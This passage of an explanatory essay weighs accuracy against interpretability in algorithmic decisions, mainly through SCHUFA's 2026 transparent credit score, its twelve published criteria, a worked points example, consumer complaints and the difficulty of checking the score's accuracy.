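A stronger objection is that an accurate model may not improve patients' health. We know aspirin works from what happens to people who take it. A high AUC on old hospital records is much weaker evidence that a model works. The neural network for pneumonia did best on such records, yet it might have sent patients with asthma home to die.

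The two sides disagree less than they appear to. London objects to always preferring simple models, and Hatherley and colleagues object to always preferring accurate ones. A trial could settle many of their disagreements by giving some hospitals the black box and others the interpretable model, then comparing patient outcomes. Hacker and colleagues' legal test also requires evidence from real clinics.

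### Who should choose?

Grote and Buchholz, in *Shaking up the dogma*, argue that choosing between accuracy and interpretability doesn't always require a moral judgement. In their view, a real trade-off exists only if nobody can have both and neither option is clearly better. For records with meaningful columns, a developer can often have both. In other cases, the model's purpose makes one option clearly better. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, is very hard to understand, but scientists can treat its predictions as hypotheses and check them in the laboratory, so for now they have good reason to choose the most accurate version.

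A developer may also be able to escape the trade-off over time by starting with an opaque model, learning which parts of it matter, and then building a simpler one. Grote and Buchholz acknowledge that nobody had tried this with AlphaFold. They also don't extend their argument to large general-purpose models, whose accuracy is hard to define.

Grote and Buchholz's argument works better for predictions about proteins than for decisions about people. A benefits office could say that its model's only purpose is to predict correctly, but that would assume that claimants' interest in knowing the reasons doesn't count, which is a moral and legal judgement. Nobody has to make that judgement if measurements show that a readable model is just as accurate. Otherwise, someone has to decide how many extra mistakes an explanation is worth. Grote and Buchholz accept that some cases may require moral values.

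In medicine, the doctor and patient can make much of the decision about how to balance accuracy and explanation together, and a court can review it afterwards. A lender makes that decision once for everyone who applies, and has a stake in the outcome. In the Upstart dispute, the firm and its monitor disagreed, and neither could overrule the other. Legislators or regulators are better placed to set minimum levels of accuracy and explanation for decisions on this scale, because they can consider the borrowers' losses as well as the lender's.

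Regulators would need better evidence than firms usually publish. They could require a lender, before it uses a black box, to report the accuracy of the best readable model it could build, tested on the same applicants, with error rates for each group. If the lender reports only that its black box has an AUC of 0.78, nobody can tell whether applicants lost an explanation in return for better predictions.

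## What happened when a credit bureau made its score transparent?

In March 2026 the German credit bureau SCHUFA introduced a score that people can add up for themselves. The company expected it to predict defaults about as well as the scores it replaces. But SCHUFA also said that newer data would have allowed a better score, and that it gave up this improvement to make the score easier to explain. Most firms were still using the old scores when the new one appeared.

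### More than 50 scores

SCHUFA has data on more than 68 million people, nearly every adult in Germany. Before the reform it offered well over 50 scores, according to heise online's article *NextGen Scoring*. Six covered whole industries, such as banking or telecommunications, and the rest were for particular transactions or individual clients. Tanja Birkholz, the chief executive, said the old system was meant to achieve "very good selectivity", the ability to separate people who will default from people who won't.

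SCHUFA lists two methods for its credit scoring, logistic regression and gradient tree boosting, but consumers couldn't see how either worked. For the industry scores, SCHUFA named only five broad types of data, including general data such as date of birth. Critics long called the scoring a "black box", according to ntv's *Wie entsteht mein Schufa-Score?* (2026).

The base score that SCHUFA showed consumers was a weighted average, and Birkholz said it played no real part in decisions. SCHUFA also put a simulator online to show people how a new contract would affect their rating. But when someone asked what would happen if they applied for a credit card at a new bank, the company could only say that it depended on the individual case. The result depended on six inputs, including how many cards the person had and how old the oldest one was, and the effect of each input depended on the others.

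### Removing what was hard to explain

SCHUFA started the redesign in 2022. It first decided to have one score for most purposes, with 10 to 15 inputs, and to exempt only models built for individual clients.

The bureau then removed interactions between inputs as far as possible. Andre Muhle, who ran the department for decision-making strategies, said that at most two or three inputs would still matter for a credit card application. Without interactions, a given fact adds the same amount to everyone's score, so a bureau can round the amounts to whole points and print them in a table.

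SCHUFA also wanted risk to move in only one direction as an input rises. Without that constraint, a model might assign people with one new loan a lower risk than people with none, and people with two loans a higher risk than both groups. The dip may be real, but it is hard to explain to someone with no loans. Muhle said that under the new approach, taking out one or more loans in the past year would steadily increase the risk.

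SCHUFA dropped some inputs that it found hard to explain, such as the number of credit cards. Birkholz ruled out complex AI models because they would mean a further "loss of explainability", and said the company would keep using logistic regression.

### What did simplicity cost?

SCHUFA had built its industry scores in 2016 from data for 2014. Since then, comparison websites, very small loans and online shopping had all grown. Muhle said that accounting for these changes would by itself have improved the score significantly, but that removing the hard-to-explain parts cancelled the gain.

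This means simplification sacrificed some accuracy, even though the new score was no less accurate than the old one. Suppose the old score had an AUC of 0.80, and a new score with all the old complexity would have reached 0.82. (SCHUFA gave no figures, so these are invented.) If the simple new score has an AUC of 0.80, it matches the old score but is 0.02 below what a complex new score would have achieved.

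Making the formula readable accounts for only part of that loss in accuracy. SCHUFA also merged several industry scores into one, although people may fail to pay a phone bill for different reasons than they fail to repay a bank loan. It could have published six readable tables instead, which might have predicted better and would still have let people work out their scores. Tests on other tabular data have found only small losses from leaving out interactions, so SCHUFA's account is plausible, but SCHUFA doesn't separate the effects of the changes.

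It is also unclear whether "the same level" means the old model's current accuracy or its accuracy when it was new. That model is based on data from 2014, so it probably predicts less well today. Matching its current accuracy would be easier, and would suggest that transparency caused a larger loss of accuracy. Muhle was also describing an expected result, because SCHUFA hadn't yet settled on the final model.

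### Adding up one applicant's points

SCHUFA had hoped to launch the score by the end of 2024. In 2025 it postponed the launch again, to early 2026, because too few companies had switched, according to BIIA, an association for the business information industry. Huertas reports in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms* that the reform took effect on 17 March 2026.

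The new score runs from 100 to 999 points and adds up twelve criteria. Jäger (2026), in *Neuerungen bei der Schufa*, reprints the minimum and maximum for each, and SCHUFA's website gives many of the steps in between. Here is the calculation for an invented applicant who has never missed a payment:

| Criterion | Applicant | Points | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment defaults | None | 264 | 264 |
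| Age of oldest bank contract | 10 years | 49 | 69 |
| Age of oldest credit card | 6 years | 59 | 81 |
| Time at current address | 12 years | 63 | 94 |
| Age of newest credit line | No credit line | 36 | 36 |
| Inquiries and new contracts for current accounts and credit cards, past 12 months | One | 82 | 117 |
| Inquiries from outside banking, past 12 months | Two | 71 | 99 |
| Instalment loans taken out, past 12 months | None | 66 | 66 |
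| Longest remaining term of an instalment loan | No loan | 61 | 61 |
| Status of instalment loans | No loan | 9 | 19 |
| Mortgage | None | 0 | 55 |
| Identity check | Done | 38 | 38 |
| Total | | 798 | 999 |

This applicant is in the top class, which runs from 776 to 999 according to Expatica, a website for people living abroad. Suppose they move to another city for work and open an account at a new bank. According to SCHUFA, people get no points for their address in the first seven months, so the applicant loses 63. A second account inquiry within the year lowers the points for that criterion from 82 to 44 on SCHUFA's published scale. The new total is 697, which is 79 points below the top class, though the applicant still hasn't missed a payment.

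Anyone can now do this calculation before they move, which was impossible with the old scores. The second inquiry takes the same 38 points off every applicant's score, whatever else is in their file. One event can still affect several criteria. If this applicant took out an instalment loan running for more than six years, they would lose all 61 points for the remaining term, 9 for the loan status and some of the 66 for recent loans.

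The table also lets outsiders check SCHUFA's claims about the new score. SCHUFA says inquiries had a weight of 40 per cent in the old bank score and have about 20 per cent in the new one. The new figure is consistent with the table, in which the two inquiry criteria are worth up to 216 of the 999 points, or 22 per cent. Outsiders could not have checked the old figure this way.

Sources disagree about how many criteria the twelve replaced. Hesse (2026), in *Neuer Schufa-Score*, gives a figure of around 100. IamExpat's *What are the new changes to Germany’s SCHUFA credit score system?* gives 250, and *The new SCHUFA score*, from BBVA, a bank that already uses the score, gives about 250 data points. These may be counts of different things, since one criterion can draw on several data points, and different scores used different inputs. SCHUFA's public description of the old industry scores doesn't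 resolve the disagreement because it lists only the five broad types of data.

### What the points leave unexplained

A person who knows that they have 697 points still doesn't know how likely SCHUFA thinks they are to default. The old scores used percentages, which SCHUFA says it dropped for clarity. The table explains the score, but it doesn't show how many points a particular bank requires or what else the bank considers, so a rejected applicant can't learn from it why the bank refused them.

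The reasons behind the points are also partly hidden. In conference slides, Blasek (2025) welcomes the clearer criteria and the removal of age and neighbourhood wealth from the score, but asks whether consumers are moving "from one black box into the next", because SCHUFA justifies the points for each criterion by referring to its own statistics.

Some of the points look odd. According to SCHUFA, a person without a credit card gets 24 points. If they get their first card, their points drop to zero for six months, then rise to 14, and to 23 after a year, still one fewer than they had without a card. SCHUFA says that having no card involves no credit risk, while a new cardholder hasn't yet shown that they can handle one. The scoring may be statistically sound, but only someone with the data could check it.

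Age still matters indirectly. On SCHUFA's scale, a 22-year-old who opened their first account with an overdraft at 18 gets 23 of the 69 points for the oldest bank contract, and can't raise that by behaving well. According to Jäger, SCHUFA replied that two thirds of people aged 18 to 25 have a score classed as good or excellent.

### Two kinds of complaint

In June 2026 vzbv, Germany's federation of consumer organisations, published a review of cases its advice centres had handled between March and May. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026) describes people whose rating fell when the system changed, although their finances had stayed the same. Some asked SCHUFA why and received only general information about the method. The federation selected striking cases and says they can't show how common such problems are.

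Some of these complaints are about not understanding the score. A person whose rating dropped from excellent to acceptable can look up every point in the new score, but can't explain the drop without the old formula, which SCHUFA didn't publish. The old and new values also aren't directly comparable. This problem should fade as people get used to the new scale.

Other people understood the rules but disagreed with them. They objected to losing points for moving house, switching to a cheaper bank or never having needed a credit card. One asked, "What does my flat have to do with my finances?" Another had more than €300,000 in available funds and no debts, but scored 695. The twelve criteria include neither savings nor income, so having more money in the bank would not have raised that score.

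Complaints of this second kind are partly a result of transparency, since people can object to a specific rule only if they know about it. Knowing the rules may also lead people to change their behaviour. Some told the advice centres that they felt pressure to stay with their providers to protect their points. Blasek worries that the score could discourage the switching that keeps markets competitive. If many people keep old accounts open just for the points, the age of an account may become a worse sign of reliability, and the published score would become less accurate over time.

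A readable score also helps people find errors in their data. One consumer noticed that SCHUFA had recorded the wrong age for their address, a factor worth up to 94 points. But SCHUFA offered to correct it only if they supplied a registration certificate, which they would have to pay for.

### Which score does the bank see?

People can use the new score to understand a company's decision only if the company used that score to make it. SCHUFA said about 25 per cent of the companies that had used its industry scores had adopted the new one, including 8 of its 100 largest score customers. It expected about 50 per cent of all customers and 25 of the top 100 to be using the new score by the end of 2026. Companies have until the end of 2028 to switch, and banks generally have to notify their supervisor and get its approval first.

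Few of the largest customers had switched, so the new score may have been used in less than 25 per cent of actual credit checks. The invented applicant could see 798 points in SCHUFA's app and still be turned down because of an old bank score they can't calculate. So the duty to explain those old scores, which Germany's Federal Court of Justice set out in October 2026, still matters to people applying for credit.

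In September 2026 the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung reported that SCHUFA was selling other assessments alongside the new score. According to Hesse's account of their findings, SCHUFA had offered banks a separate mortgage score since the summer of 2025, and banks requested it about 300 times a week. Some large clients could also get data from 40 further criteria. The consumer federation and AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors automated decisions, objected that consumers couldn't follow these assessments the way they could follow the new score.

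SCHUFA denied breaking a promise. It said it had never announced that it would offer only one score, and that the new one replaces just the six industry scores. That is hard to reconcile with its earlier presentation, in which, according to heise online, the company aimed for "One score for all" and exempted only very individual models. A standard mortgage score for banks doesn't seem to fit that exemption.

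Demand for the additional products suggests that some lenders think twelve criteria leave out something useful, but it doesn't measure how much accuracy the new score lost. Mortgages are larger and run longer than most other loans, and they are secured on property, so a lender might want a separate score for them even if the general score were as accurate as possible. Banks can also ask for additional data without gaining much from it.

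### Who can check the accuracy?

No independent figure for the new score's accuracy appears to be public. SCHUFA says that external experts have confirmed the selectivity of its scoring methods and that it has disclosed those methods to the data protection regulator. But it doesn't name the experts or give their results, and its statement covers its scoring methods in general rather than the new score specifically.

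Companies that buy the score may be better able to test it. In July 2026 NDR and Süddeutsche Zeitung reported that SCHUFA keeps historical data on millions of consumers, including loans, debts and insolvencies, some of which it may have been required to delete. banking.vision's *The Schufa shadow database* reports that SCHUFA doesn't deny this, and says corporate clients can use the data to test the current score. For example, a bank can calculate the current score using people's data from several years ago and see how many later defaulted. So privacy law may require the deletion of the kind of records needed to test accuracy.

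To measure how much simplification reduces accuracy, a tester would have to fit a complex model to equally recent data and try it on the same borrowers, not just compare the new score with the old ones.

### A simple model can stay secret

SCHUFA could have simplified its model without publishing the points. It had already started letting customers see its complete algorithm if they signed a confidentiality agreement.

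*Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (Zhong, Chen and Rudin, 2025) explains why a firm might want a readable model and still hide it. A competitor can copy a model by submitting many invented applications and fitting its own model to the answers. Explanations make this easier. If a lender says it refuses everyone with an income below 5,000, the competitor learns the result for all such applicants from a single reply. Zhong and colleagues fear that firms will therefore keep using black boxes.

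Their solution is to give each applicant a true but narrow reason. It works for models made of rules, where meeting all the conditions of any one rule leads to a refusal:

1. The program finds a rule that led to the refusal, such as "income below 5,000".
2. It adds a limited number of other conditions that the applicant also meets, choosing them so that the explanation covers as few past applicants as possible.
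3. If an earlier explanation also fits a new applicant, it gives that one again and reveals nothing new.

A 20-year-old might be given the explanation "income below 5,000 and aged 20 or under". Suppose 200 of 1,000 past applicants had incomes that low, but only 30 of the 200 were aged 20 or under. The full rule would reveal the decision for all 200, while the narrow explanation would reveal it for only 30.

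Zhong and colleagues call this completely faithful, because every applicant who fits the description would be refused. They point out that the lender could split its rule into one for people aged 20 or under and one for everyone older without changing any decisions. But the applicant could reasonably conclude that age was part of the problem, try again at 21, and be refused again. American credit law requires lenders to name factors they actually scored, so an added condition like this could also make a notice inaccurate.

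SCHUFA probably had less to lose by publishing than a firm whose main asset is its formula. A competitor can easily copy the twelve criteria, but it can't calculate anyone's points without knowing how many companies have inquired about them and how old their bank contracts are. SCHUFA holds those records, so it still controls most of the score's value.
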